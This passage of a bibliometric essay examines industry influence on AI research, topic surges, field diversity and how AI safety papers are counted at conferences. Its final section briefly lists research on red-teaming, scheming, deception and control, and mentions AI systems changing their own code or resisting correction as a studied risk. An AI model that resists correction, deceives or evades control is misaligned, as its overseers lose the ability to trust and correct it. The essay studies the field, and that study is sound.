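Gnewuch and Ruas took funding information from Scopus, a database that extracts it from papers' acknowledgements. The 49,811 papers they studied come from conferences including ICML, ICLR, ACL and CVPR. They left out NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, because they could not match it in the database.

Industry funding and industry authorship are different measures. A Google engineer may not acknowledge her salary as funding, in which case her paper doesn't count as industry-funded. A professor's paper does count if he acknowledges a Google grant, even if nobody at Google helped write it. The fall from 11% to 9% could mean that companies gave less money or that authors acknowledged it less often. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies have moved some of their work from conferences to preprints and their own websites.

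Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with no acknowledged funding. These medians support the claim that industry-funded papers attract more attention. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% in the other two groups, but this comparison is misleading. They divided each group's h5-index by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from the past five years have at least 570 citations each, so for the industry-funded group

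570 / 4,801 = 11.9%.

The citation threshold differs between groups. Papers with public or non-profit funding had an h5-index of 893, meaning 893 of them had at least 893 citations each. The index also tends to grow more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing it by the paper count favours small groups, and the industry-funded group was by far the smallest.

Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives about 1.8%, so most of the variation in citations between papers must come from something else.

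They also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, but their evidence for this is thin. The share of citations going to industry-funded work was 2 percentage points higher in industry-funded papers than the average across all three groups. By the same measure, each of the other two groups favoured its own kind of paper by more.

### Preprints from 2021 to 2025

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, have newer data on authorship. They collected preprints from arXiv's artificial intelligence category and used a language model to classify the institutions on each one. The number of preprints rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. The shares below follow from their counts, leaving out papers whose institutions they could not identify:

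| Year | Classified papers | Companies only | Companies and universities | Universities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,498 | 8.6% | 29.7% | 61.7% |
| 2022 | 10,366 | 7.9% | 30.7% | 61.3% |
| 2023 | 15,626 | 7.8% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| 2024 | 23,341 | 8.1% | 27.5% | 64.4% |
| 2025 | 28,370 | 9.1% | 26.2% | 64.6% |

The number of company-only papers more than tripled, from 729 to 2,594, but their share stayed near 9% because the number of other papers grew at a similar rate.

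After correction for missing data, the share of papers with at least one company author is about 36% in both 2021 and 2025. The uncorrected share fell from 38% to 35%, probably because of the missing data. Maganur and Kejriwal could not classify about a third of the papers, so they checked 50 of the unknown ones by hand for each year and assigned the rest in the same proportions. The correction is rough, since each paper they checked for 2025 stands for 329 others, but it gives no sign of a large shift in either direction.

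They also asked whether company and university researchers write together as often as chance would produce. Larger teams are more likely to include both, and the average team grew from 4.4 authors to 5.5, so joint papers could have become more common without any change in whom people prefer to work with. Their Normalized Collaboration Index corrects for team size:

index = observed share of joint papers / share expected if authors teamed up at random.

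Suppose a fraction p of authors work at universities and the rest at companies. A random team of k authors includes both kinds with probability

P(k) = 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ,

because the only teams that don't mix are those drawn entirely from one side. If 80% of authors work at universities, a two-author paper is mixed with probability 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 32%, and a five-author paper with probability 67%. In a month when half the papers have two authors and half have five, chance would produce about 50% joint papers. If the observed share is 20%, the index is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40.

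The actual index was between about 0.23 and 0.37 in most months, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after correcting for unknown papers. Maganur and Kejriwal see this as evidence of an institutional divide and name the compute divide as a likely cause.

However, people mostly write with colleagues at their own institution rather than choosing co-authors at random from the whole field, so the same index for researchers in Paris and Berlin would probably also be well below 1. The trend is more informative than the level. If rising compute costs were driving universities and companies apart, the index should have fallen as models became more expensive to train. It showed no clear trend in language processing and machine learning, and rose slightly in human-computer interaction. Rising costs may also have led some academics to work with companies, which would hide a growing divide among the rest.

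### Steering and selection

None of these measures shows whether companies change what researchers study. If papers with industry ties are mostly about topics that companies care about, the cause could be steering, in which a tie to a company changes a researcher's choice of problem, or selection, in which companies hire or fund people who already work on those topics.

Like selection by reviewers, selection by funders can change a field even if no researcher changes topic. Suppose 50 researchers work on topic A and 50 on topic B, and each publishes one paper a year. If a company funds 20 of the researchers on A, and each of them then publishes three papers a year, A's share of papers rises from 50% to 64% (90 of 140), even though every researcher can truthfully say that the company never influenced her choice of topic.

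*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that companies can bias a field by funding research selectively, even without misconduct by the researchers they support. This bias can grow because funded scientists publish more and rise to prestigious positions where their views carry more weight. The paper also discusses "industrial distraction", in which companies promote sound research that draws attention away from their own products. Tobacco companies, for example, supported research on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer, and this drew attention away from smoking as a cause.

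A company can steer research more directly when it employs the researcher. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) begins with the case of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. By its account, Google dismissed her in December 2020 after she and senior managers disagreed over a paper on the risks of large language models. Two years earlier, while Gebru worked at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini had published evidence of gender and racial bias in commercial face recognition systems. Companies evidently tolerate some research critical of their industry, and one dispute can't show how often they block it. A public dismissal could also discourage other employees from proposing such research, and publication data would not include the projects they never proposed.

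### Researchers who move to companies

The best evidence for selection comes from the careers of researchers who leave universities. Jurowetzki and colleagues reconstructed these careers from the affiliations on 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020, and estimated what affects an academic's chance of moving to a company in a given year. Researchers who worked on deep learning were more likely to move, as were those whose papers had more citations. Companies therefore recruited many people who already worked on topics the companies wanted.

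To measure the effect of moving to industry, Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each researcher who moved with one who stayed. The two had the same number of years on record and were similar in main field, publications, citations and gender. Those who moved gained influence at first, as measured by citations, but the gain shrank the longer they spent in industry.

This comparison concerns citations, but the same design could separate steering from selection if it tracked topics. The figures below are invented:

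| Share of papers on deep learning | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who moved to companies | 60% | 75% |
| Similar researchers who stayed | 60% | 70% |
| All academics who stayed | 30% | 40% |

Moving to a company accounts for only 5 of the 35 percentage points by which company researchers' share exceeds the average academic's. These researchers were already 30 points above the average academic before they moved. Their share then rose by 15 points, while that of similar researchers who stayed in academia rose by 10.

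Even this design would miss some of industry's influence. A student may choose deep learning because she hopes that Google will hire her. If it hires her years later, the data would show only that she already worked on deep learning. Jurowetzki and colleagues similarly suggest that people attracted to corporate careers may choose fields that suit industry. They had no data on salaries, so they could not distinguish this from researchers moving to companies for better data and hardware.

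### Comparing what the two sectors publish

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares papers by company teams, university teams and joint teams at AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely than those by university teams to be in the most cited tenth. University teams scored higher on novelty, measured by how unusual the combination of works in a paper's reference list was. Their median novelty score in 2020 was 2.8 times that of company teams. The differences remained after controlling for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

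Teams that combined academic and industry researchers produced less novel work than purely academic teams. This may be because working with a company makes academics more conventional, or because companies choose partners whose work already resembles their own.

An unusual reference list is also weak evidence that a paper studies an unusual problem. Liang and colleagues controlled for five broad subfields, such as computer vision and robotics. Papers on recognising tumours and on recognising products in a shop both belong to computer vision, so this comparison can't show whether companies favour one problem over the other.

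Liang and colleagues also found that company teams cite one another disproportionately often, more so than university teams do. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers show less preference for citing their own group than other papers do. The results are compatible because Liang and colleagues grouped papers by employer, while Gnewuch and Ruas grouped them by funding. Whether industry research appears insular can therefore depend on how researchers define an industry tie.

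Company and university research seem to be converging, at least in language processing. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, extracted items such as methods, tools and datasets from papers published between 2000 and 2022. The two sectors' papers became more similar over time, particularly after major technical changes, and ideas flowed in both directions.

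This convergence could have occurred because academics moved towards companies' interests, or because both sectors adopted a new method that worked. The measure can also miss differences between problems studied with the same tools. Someone who uses BERT to analyse legal contracts and someone who uses it to analyse poems would look similar on this measure, although a company might pay for only one of these projects.

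### A test for topical bias

Research on social media offers an example of how to test whether industry ties go with particular topics. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or collaborated with their employees. They found such a tie for 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified one from the article itself in only 20% of cases.

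They then linked articles that cited the same works and used software to divide the resulting network into five topics. If ties were unrelated to topic, about half the articles on each topic would have had one. Articles on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis fitted this expectation. Articles on misinformation sharing had ties more often than expected, and those on platform dynamics less often.

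This pattern is consistent with industrial distraction. The misinformation articles often described experiments in which people decided whether to share false headlines. Such experiments direct attention to users' choices, whereas research on platform dynamics is more likely to reveal harms that the platforms cause.

Differences in access to data could also explain the pattern. For years, researchers could get data from Twitter, now X, without a partnership, and only about 1% of authors had ties to that company. If studies of platform dynamics relied more on Twitter data, fewer of them would have needed an industry tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or supported people whose priorities already suited them.

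They also found evidence that public records miss most company funding. They compared these records with the CVs of journal editors in the field, and only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public data. Machine learning researchers may acknowledge funding more reliably, but the 9% that Gnewuch and Ruas found for 2022 is likely an underestimate as well.

The same test could be run on machine learning, but it would need narrow topics. Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding for 11% of papers at language conferences and 10% at machine learning conferences, close to the 10% average for all the conferences they studied. At the level of whole fields, there is little sign of topical bias, though companies could still favour some topics within each field. A study that found such a bias could then check whether researchers had worked on the favoured topics before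 their first tie to a company.

### The case for industry's influence

If companies steer researchers, they may sometimes improve the researchers' choice of problems. A company with millions of users learns quickly where its systems fail, while an academic who relies on published benchmarks may spend years on a problem that rarely arises in practice. If the company tells her about a more common failure, it influences her choice by giving her better information.

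Commercial research has also produced a good deal of basic science. Researchers at Google developed the transformer in 2017, and companies put it to use almost immediately. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson point out that AI lacks the division of labour common in other fields, where universities do basic research and companies apply it. Companies have given academics trained models to study and software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. They also let their researchers publish, and Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest they do so partly to attract talented people who want academic recognition.

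The main concern is that industry will neglect problems that nobody can profit from solving. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson compare AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where investment neglects the needs of poorer countries. MIT IDE expects consumers to benefit from industry's investment but warns that public-interest alternatives to important AI tools may become scarce.

Public funders have much less to spend than companies do. In 2021, the US government's non-defence agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, the same amount that Alphabet spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. This gap matters more for some neglected problems than for others. A university needs very little money to study how a small public dataset misrepresents a minority group, but it can't independently check how a company's largest model behaves unless the company gives it access or someone pays for a comparable model. Ahmed, Wahed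 and Thompson therefore argue that governments should make sure academics have the means to audit companies' models and build alternatives in the public interest, rather than aim for academia to do any particular share of AI research.

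## Why topics surge, and whether the field has narrowed

Companies' share of AI preprints hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, but the topics changed a great deal. At the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, fewer than 340 papers a year had a key phrase containing "language model" until 2022. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban call such a jump a "topical phase transition", in which a topic stays marginal for years and then surges at several conferences within one to three years.

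A field narrows when its topics become less varied. A surge in one topic can have the opposite effect, because the field becomes more varied if a small topic grows at the expense of a dominant one.

### Growth in papers and growth in share

Khanbayov and Kurban found an equally abrupt rise in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They contrast both topics with reinforcement learning, which grew every year without a sudden jump. Dividing their counts by the number of papers the conferences accepted gives each topic's share:

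| Topic | Earlier papers | Papers in 2025 | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | under 340 (2022) | 3,720 | under 3.9% | 18.8% |
| Diffusion models | 128 (2022) | 2,101 | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 138 (2017) | 1,202 | 5.6% | 6.1% |

The number of reinforcement learning papers grew almost ninefold in eight years, but the conferences grew eightfold, so the topic's share of papers barely changed. Diffusion models had 1,696 papers in 2024, or 11.8% of that year's total. In 2025 the number of diffusion papers rose, but their share fell.

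The rows overlap because a paper on training a language model by trial and error can count towards two of them. Khanbayov and Kurban think such work may explain why reinforcement learning grew faster in 2024 and 2025.

The size of the language-model surge depends heavily on the definition. Under the narrower label "large language models", the 2025 share falls to 6.5%. Hao and colleagues counted all foundation models at eight conferences and put the share at 34.6% for 2024.

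For *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 168,331 papers from 77 conferences across computer science, well beyond machine learning. They used a small language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers were about large language models.

| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on large language models | 503 | 1,105 | 1,595 | 2,027 | 3,854 | 7,109 |

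This rise is smoother. The number nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023, while Khanbayov and Kurban's count almost tripled. One reason is that Xia and colleagues count BERT as a large language model, and nearly half of language-processing papers already cited BERT in 2021. The topic was therefore large by their definition well before ChatGPT came out. By 2024 it made up over 60% of papers at language conferences, around 20% at machine learning conferences and about 10% in computer vision, but very little of theoretical computer science.

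Part of the surge may also be relabelling. A researcher who wrote about "neural machine translation" in 2019 might now use a general-purpose language model to translate, and so use different key phrases while still working on translation. Khanbayov and Kurban found that translation papers at ACL peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. Their counts can't show how many translation researchers left the problem and how many now describe it differently.

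### Spotting a surge in advance

Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to identify topics that were about to surge. They looked for topics that met four criteria:

- The topic first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

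They set these thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022. They classified a topic as having "exploded" if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022.

| | Exploded | Did not explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met all four criteria | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Did not meet them | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| All topics | 30 | 193 | 223 |

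The criteria selected 71 of the 223 topics, and 19 of those 71 exploded, a precision of 27%. In all, 30 topics exploded, so recall was 63% (19/30) and the base rate was 13.5% (30/223). A topic that met the criteria was therefore twice as likely to explode as the average topic, and almost four times as likely as one that did not meet them (7%). But nearly three quarters of the selected topics did not explode.

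The test was also easier than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban based the criteria on five past surges, and some of these, including language models, happened during the years they used for testing. They also wrongly say that the threefold rule doesn't depend on the field's growth. The conferences accepted 2.27 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could triple by 2025 while its share rose by only a third. Federated learning, which trains a model on data spread across many devices, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count and is recorded as a failed prediction.

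In the 2025 data, 126 topics met the criteria. If the precision stays at 27%, about 34 of them will explode, but fewer probably will if the conferences grow more slowly.

### A diversity index

The simplest measures of a field's variety use only each topic's share of papers. One of them comes from the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. For topics with shares p₁, p₂ and so on,

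diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

This is the probability that two papers drawn independently at random are on different topics. It is 0 when every paper is on the same topic. An invented field with four topics shows how it behaves:

| Topic | Papers in year 1 | Papers in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 40 | 700 |
| Vision | 30 | 150 |
| Robotics | 20 | 100 |
| Theory | 10 | 50 |

In year 1, diversity is

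1 − (0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.70.

In year 10, it is

1 − (0.70² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.475.

Diversity has fallen by about a third, although each topic has at least five times as many papers as before. If theory's share then surged from 5% to 25% and the other three topics' shares fell to 55%, 12% and 8%, diversity would rise to 0.61.

### Whether variety has fallen

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied several such indices to AI preprints posted on arXiv up to August 2020. They identified AI papers by arXiv subject category and, in other fields, by AI terms in the abstracts, then used software to sort the words in the abstracts into more than 500 topics.

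Some of their indices used only topic shares, but one, the Rao–Stirling index, multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. Two topics are far apart if they rarely occur in the same paper. A field split between translation and summarisation therefore scores lower than one split between translation and walking robots. They also used Weitzman's index, which adds up distances between topics and ignores how many papers each topic has.

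The indices that use topic shares rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's index rose earlier, then mostly levelled off. The broad pattern held when Klinger and colleagues changed their definition of AI, used different topic software, or sampled the same number of papers from each year, although some versions showed a late decline. They conclude that their findings are "broadly consistent with the idea of a narrowing". That conclusion seems too strong, because a plateau after a steep rise leaves the field more varied than it was in 2012.

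Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with and without company authors. In equal-sized samples, the company papers were less varied on every index. But companies accounted for less than a fifth of participation in AI papers, and this share had not grown much, so their papers could have narrowed the field only slightly. When they compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each one published, the difference between companies and other organisations was statistically significant in only five of 18 versions of the analysis. The least varied organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT and Stanford.

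*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) covers 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021. It measures how unequal 150 topics were in size, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are equally large. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose. Zhou and colleagues consider this consistent with the arXiv study, but the two studies' results differ for 2012 to 2017, when the arXiv indices were rising. The samples may explain the difference, since half of Zhou and colleagues' papers appeared in journals, where older subjects such as fuzzy logic and expert systems are more common.

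Both datasets end before the language-model surge. Khanbayov and Kurban have newer data but did not calculate a diversity index. They report that the five largest topics take up a growing share of papers at ACL, and that the number of papers on several older language tasks, such as working out which sense of a word a writer intended, has stagnated or fallen. But at NeurIPS, established areas such as optimisation and graph neural networks still produce many papers, although their shares have fallen. Khanbayov and Kurban call NeurIPS the clearest counterexample to the idea that new topics are simply replacing old ones.

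The invented field above shows how both observations can be true. A falling share matters to a student competing for reviewers' attention or a job. The number of papers matters more for whether a line of research survives, because a topic with 50 active researchers can continue whatever the rest of the field does. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also found that several classical machine learning topics declined between 2019 and 2024. But the target sample was about 1,500 papers per community each year, so the data can't show whether the number of papers fell.

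Changes in writing style can also look like a narrowing of topics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers in several sciences. Papers in health and the life sciences seemed to become more alike after 2022, but much of this effect disappeared when the analysis left out 105 stock phrases. Physics and mathematics showed almost no change. Measurements of machine learning papers could have the same problem, especially if many authors use the same language models to write their abstracts.

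Klinger and colleagues value variety partly because neglected ideas can turn out to matter, as neural networks did. They also point out that some variety may be useless, for example when researchers keep to old methods because they lack the skills or hardware to change. A diversity index counts useful and useless variety equally.

### Researchers who move, and papers that move

A conference's topic mix can change because researchers take up new topics or because they send the same work to a different conference. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, tried to separate these two causes. He used a language model to find 63,132 papers on language processing among 141,710 papers published between 2010 and 2026, without telling it where each paper had appeared.

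He followed 4,181 established authors and compared where they published in 2015–2020 and in 2021–2026.

| Type of venue | Change in the average author's share of papers |
|---|---|
| Main language conferences | −19.2 points |
| *Findings*, a second tier of those conferences | +14.8 points |
| Language workshops and resource conferences | −5.0 points |
| General machine learning venues | +8.6 points |
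| Broad AI conferences | −4.6 points |

Most of the 19-point loss went to *Findings*, which began in 2020 and publishes papers that the main conferences consider sound but don't select for their main programme. Language venues as a whole lost about nine points.

Newcomers also shifted from language venues toward general machine learning venues. Jurgens identified 3,568 people who had entered the field and written at least three papers on language as first author. Between those who started in 2019 and those who started in 2024, the share who published most of their first three papers at language venues fell from 84% to 74%, while the share who published mostly at general machine learning venues rose from 5% to 21%. The 2024 group had to write three papers in about two years to be counted, so it may over-represent fast, ambitious students.

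Since established authors moved too, and by similar amounts at every career stage, the shift in venues is not just a composition effect. To find out whether they had also changed topic, Jurgens split the change in venue shares into two parts. In an invented example, authors work on two topics:

| | Share of papers, before → after | Sent to general venues, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 80% → 50% | 5% → 10% |
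| Language models | 20% → 50% | 30% → 40% |

The overall share sent to general venues rises from 10% to 25%. The part due to topics is the change in each topic's share multiplied by the average rate at which authors sent it to general venues:

(−0.30 × 0.075) + (0.30 × 0.35) = 8.25 points.

The part due to venues is each topic's average share multiplied by the change in that rate:

(0.65 × 0.05) + (0.35 × 0.10) = 6.75 points.

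Using broad subject categories, Jurgens attributes 58% of the gain at general machine learning venues to authors sending work on the same topics to different venues, and most of the decline at language venues to a change in topics. The 58% is probably too high, because about 74% of the papers fell into one category, "Artificial Intelligence", and an author who went from grammar to language models within it would count as not having changed topic. When he used 50 narrower groups, authors who had moved away from language venues had changed topics noticeably more than those who stayed.

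Changes of venue can therefore make a surge look larger than it is. If a researcher sends a language-model paper to NeurIPS instead of a language conference, the topic's share at NeurIPS rises even though her research hasn't changed. Researchers may have a strong incentive to do this. Jurgens matched papers with similar content and found that those at general machine learning venues received about 75% more citations. When he compared papers by the same author, the difference was 118%. The matching can't rule out that authors send their best work to those venues, and he does not claim that the venue causes the extra citations.

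An earlier surge gives better evidence on changes in the research itself. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 people who published at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, just before deep learning took off. They scored how closely each person's papers in a given year resembled that person's earlier work, from 0 to 100. After 2012, about 60% of the scores were between 25 and 50, so most researchers changed their work partly rather than completely, and the most prolific changed least.

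After deep learning took off, researchers who changed direction tended to publish fewer papers, but those papers drew more citations. A score ten points higher, which indicates less change, went with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. However, the score does not distinguish a change of problem from a change of method. Bao and colleagues note that a researcher who applied deep learning to the problem she had always studied would count as having changed direction.

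### Rival explanations for a surge

Reviewers' tastes are the easiest explanation to test, because ICLR publishes its rejected papers. Suppose that language models made up 4% of submissions throughout, and that reviewers accepted them at the 32.5% rate that Xu and colleagues found for fast-growing topics, against 24.6% for everything else. Their share of accepted papers would be

(0.04 × 32.5) / (0.04 × 32.5 + 0.96 × 24.6) = 5.2%.

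Favouritism of this size could not lift a topic from 4% to 19% of published papers, so most of the surge must come from what people submitted. Reviewers could still matter indirectly, if authors chose the topic because they expected it to do well in review. To test this, a researcher could check whether submissions on a topic rise after a year in which its acceptance rate was unusually high.

A new tool is a more promising explanation. Diffusion models became popular after a 2020 paper showed how to train them well, and language-model papers multiplied in the year after ChatGPT's release. Such tools let researchers study new questions, such as why a model answers better when it first writes out intermediate steps, and make old questions easier to study. Readers could take a sample of papers from the surge and label each by whether its question depends on the new tool or predates it. If most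 papers apply the tool to old tasks, the surge is largely a change of method.

Researchers may also join a topic because others have, and this can be a sensible choice for each of them. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which each researcher does better by improving the dominant technology, although everyone would benefit if some people worked on alternatives. Citations are a further incentive, since Bao and colleagues found that researchers whose topics were gaining share were cited more.

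Imitation is hard to separate from a shared response to a new tool, because both make colleagues switch topics at about the same time. If a conference assigned some papers to reviewers at random, one could check whether those who reviewed an early paper on a topic were more likely to take up that topic than equally qualified reviewers who were not assigned the paper. Both groups would have had access to the same tools, so a difference would point to the influence of other people's work.

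Money could affect a surge through grants, company projects or the prospect of a job. Public grants are unlikely to start a surge, because grant panels tend to discount novelty and adapt more slowly than conferences, according to research that Bao and colleagues cite. But grants could sustain a surge once it has started. The best test would compare researchers who narrowly won a grant on a rising topic with those who narrowly missed one. Grants probably made little difference to their choice if both groups moved to the topic equally, but did influence it if only the winners moved.

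These causes can also reinforce one another. According to Klinger and colleagues, deep learning's early success on graphics processors attracted investment, which paid for more data and better hardware, and these made deep learning even more attractive. Monthly data on preprints, grants, hiring and model releases could help identify what started such a cycle by showing which rose first, although researchers and investors who expect a breakthrough may both act before it arrives.

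## Which safety problems get published at machine learning conferences

Safety research has grown along with the wider surge in language-model papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that safety papers rose from about one in 200 papers at the leading AI conferences in 2020 to about one in 16 in 2025. These figures depend on a narrow definition of safety. Under a broader one, the share would be larger and would probably have grown less steeply.

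### How Silva and Oduro counted

Silva and Oduro collected 69,344 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main tracks between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language. The other three specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI and accounted for only 2.5% of the papers.

A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

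| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy |
| Safety | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe |
| Reliability and explainability | Robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models |
| General machine learning | Everything else |

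Aligning a system means making it act as people intend. In unclear cases, the model had instructions to choose ethics or safety, so that the first stage would miss few relevant papers. This left 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers.

In the second stage, a model read these papers again with longer instructions and judged how central the concern was. Silva and Oduro dropped papers that mentioned it only in passing, which left 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety. Suppose the doctoral student who compresses language models adds to her abstract that hospitals could use the compressed models to keep patient records private. The first stage might keep her paper as ethics because it mentions privacy, but the second should remove it because her main concern is memory.

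To check the labels, Silva and Oduro used a model from a different family to repeat both stages on samples. The two models agreed closely on which papers to keep in the first stage (a kappa of 0.89) but much less on whether the concern was central (0.46). The exact number of safety papers is therefore uncertain, but the growth is much less uncertain because the counts before and after the second stage follow the same trend.

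| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers in 2025, even though the number of ethics papers had grown from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. The share of ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7% over that period.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, reports a similar rise at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers AI research as a whole, found safety research growing fast but still tiny compared with the rest of the field. Its data end in 2023, before the largest increase at the conferences.

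### How the definition changes the share

Silva and Oduro define safety much as leading AI companies do in their safety policies, because the companies' definition determines which risks they act on. Under this definition, a study of whether a self-driving car can recognise pedestrians in fog counts as reliability research, although most people would call it a safety problem. A study of how a small experimental network stores information counts as safety research if it gives general insight into how models reason.

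Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that includes robustness, uncertainty and the formal verification of software. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of the safety papers from that study in their own data and compared the labels:

| Silva and Oduro's class | Share of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers |
|---|---|
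| Safety | 27.3% |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

Only about a quarter of the papers classified as safety in one study are also classified as safety in the other. The classifications match much more often for ethics papers, at 81.1%.

Adding the reliability class to safety would raise the share of matches from 27.3% to 58.3%. Silva and Oduro give no total for that class, so safety's share of all papers under this broader definition is unknown. If, hypothetically, reliability made up 5% of accepted papers every year, the combined share would have about doubled, from 5.5% in 2020 to 11.4% in 2025, whereas safety's share under the narrow definition grew about thirteenfold.

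The definition also affects what safety research seems to be about. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It excluded papers that did not give safety as a motivation. Of the 383 remaining papers, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors and unusual cases in the data that make a program less accurate. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system changing its own code or resisting correction.

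Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, and that it is a mistake to equate it with preventing human extinction. They are right that many researchers use "safety" in this older sense. But their search included the term "robust", which is bound to find many papers on noisy data, and they ran it before most of the recent growth. Silva and Oduro would classify much of this work as reliability.

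### What the papers are about

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's narrower class.

| Subdomain | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a model represents information and reaches its answers | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find inputs that make it misbehave | 422 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people want | 398 |
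| Adversarial robustness | Make a model resist inputs designed to fool it | 127 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other defences around a model | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Find ways to supervise AI work that people can't easily judge | 113 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Test for harmful, biased or untrustworthy output | 91 |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of systems that pursue goals | 37 |
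| Eleven others | | 109 |

Few papers focus on the dangers that feature most in public warnings about advanced AI. Of all the papers, 28 (1.3%) are mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned).

That number is probably too low. Each paper has only one main subdomain, so a study that tricks a model into explaining how to grow a pathogen might count as red-teaming. Silva and Oduro also excluded the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers might submit a new test for dangerous capabilities. But even if the true number were five times as high, it would be only 6% of the safety papers.

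The mix of safety topics has changed as the field has grown. Interpretability and the closely related work on monitoring fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%, as chatbots gave researchers a new kind of system to study.

Agent foundations had six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, but its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the number of papers on other topics grew by hundreds. Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations "almost disappeared", based on this fall in share. Interpretability's share also fell, even though the topic grew from 19 papers to more than 400.

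Most safety papers rely on measurements that software can make automatically. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence in each abstract:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
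| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

A typical automated metric is the percentage of 500 harmful requests that a model refuses. This metric can't measure whether a refusal stopped anyone from doing harm, or how many people with innocent questions gave up.

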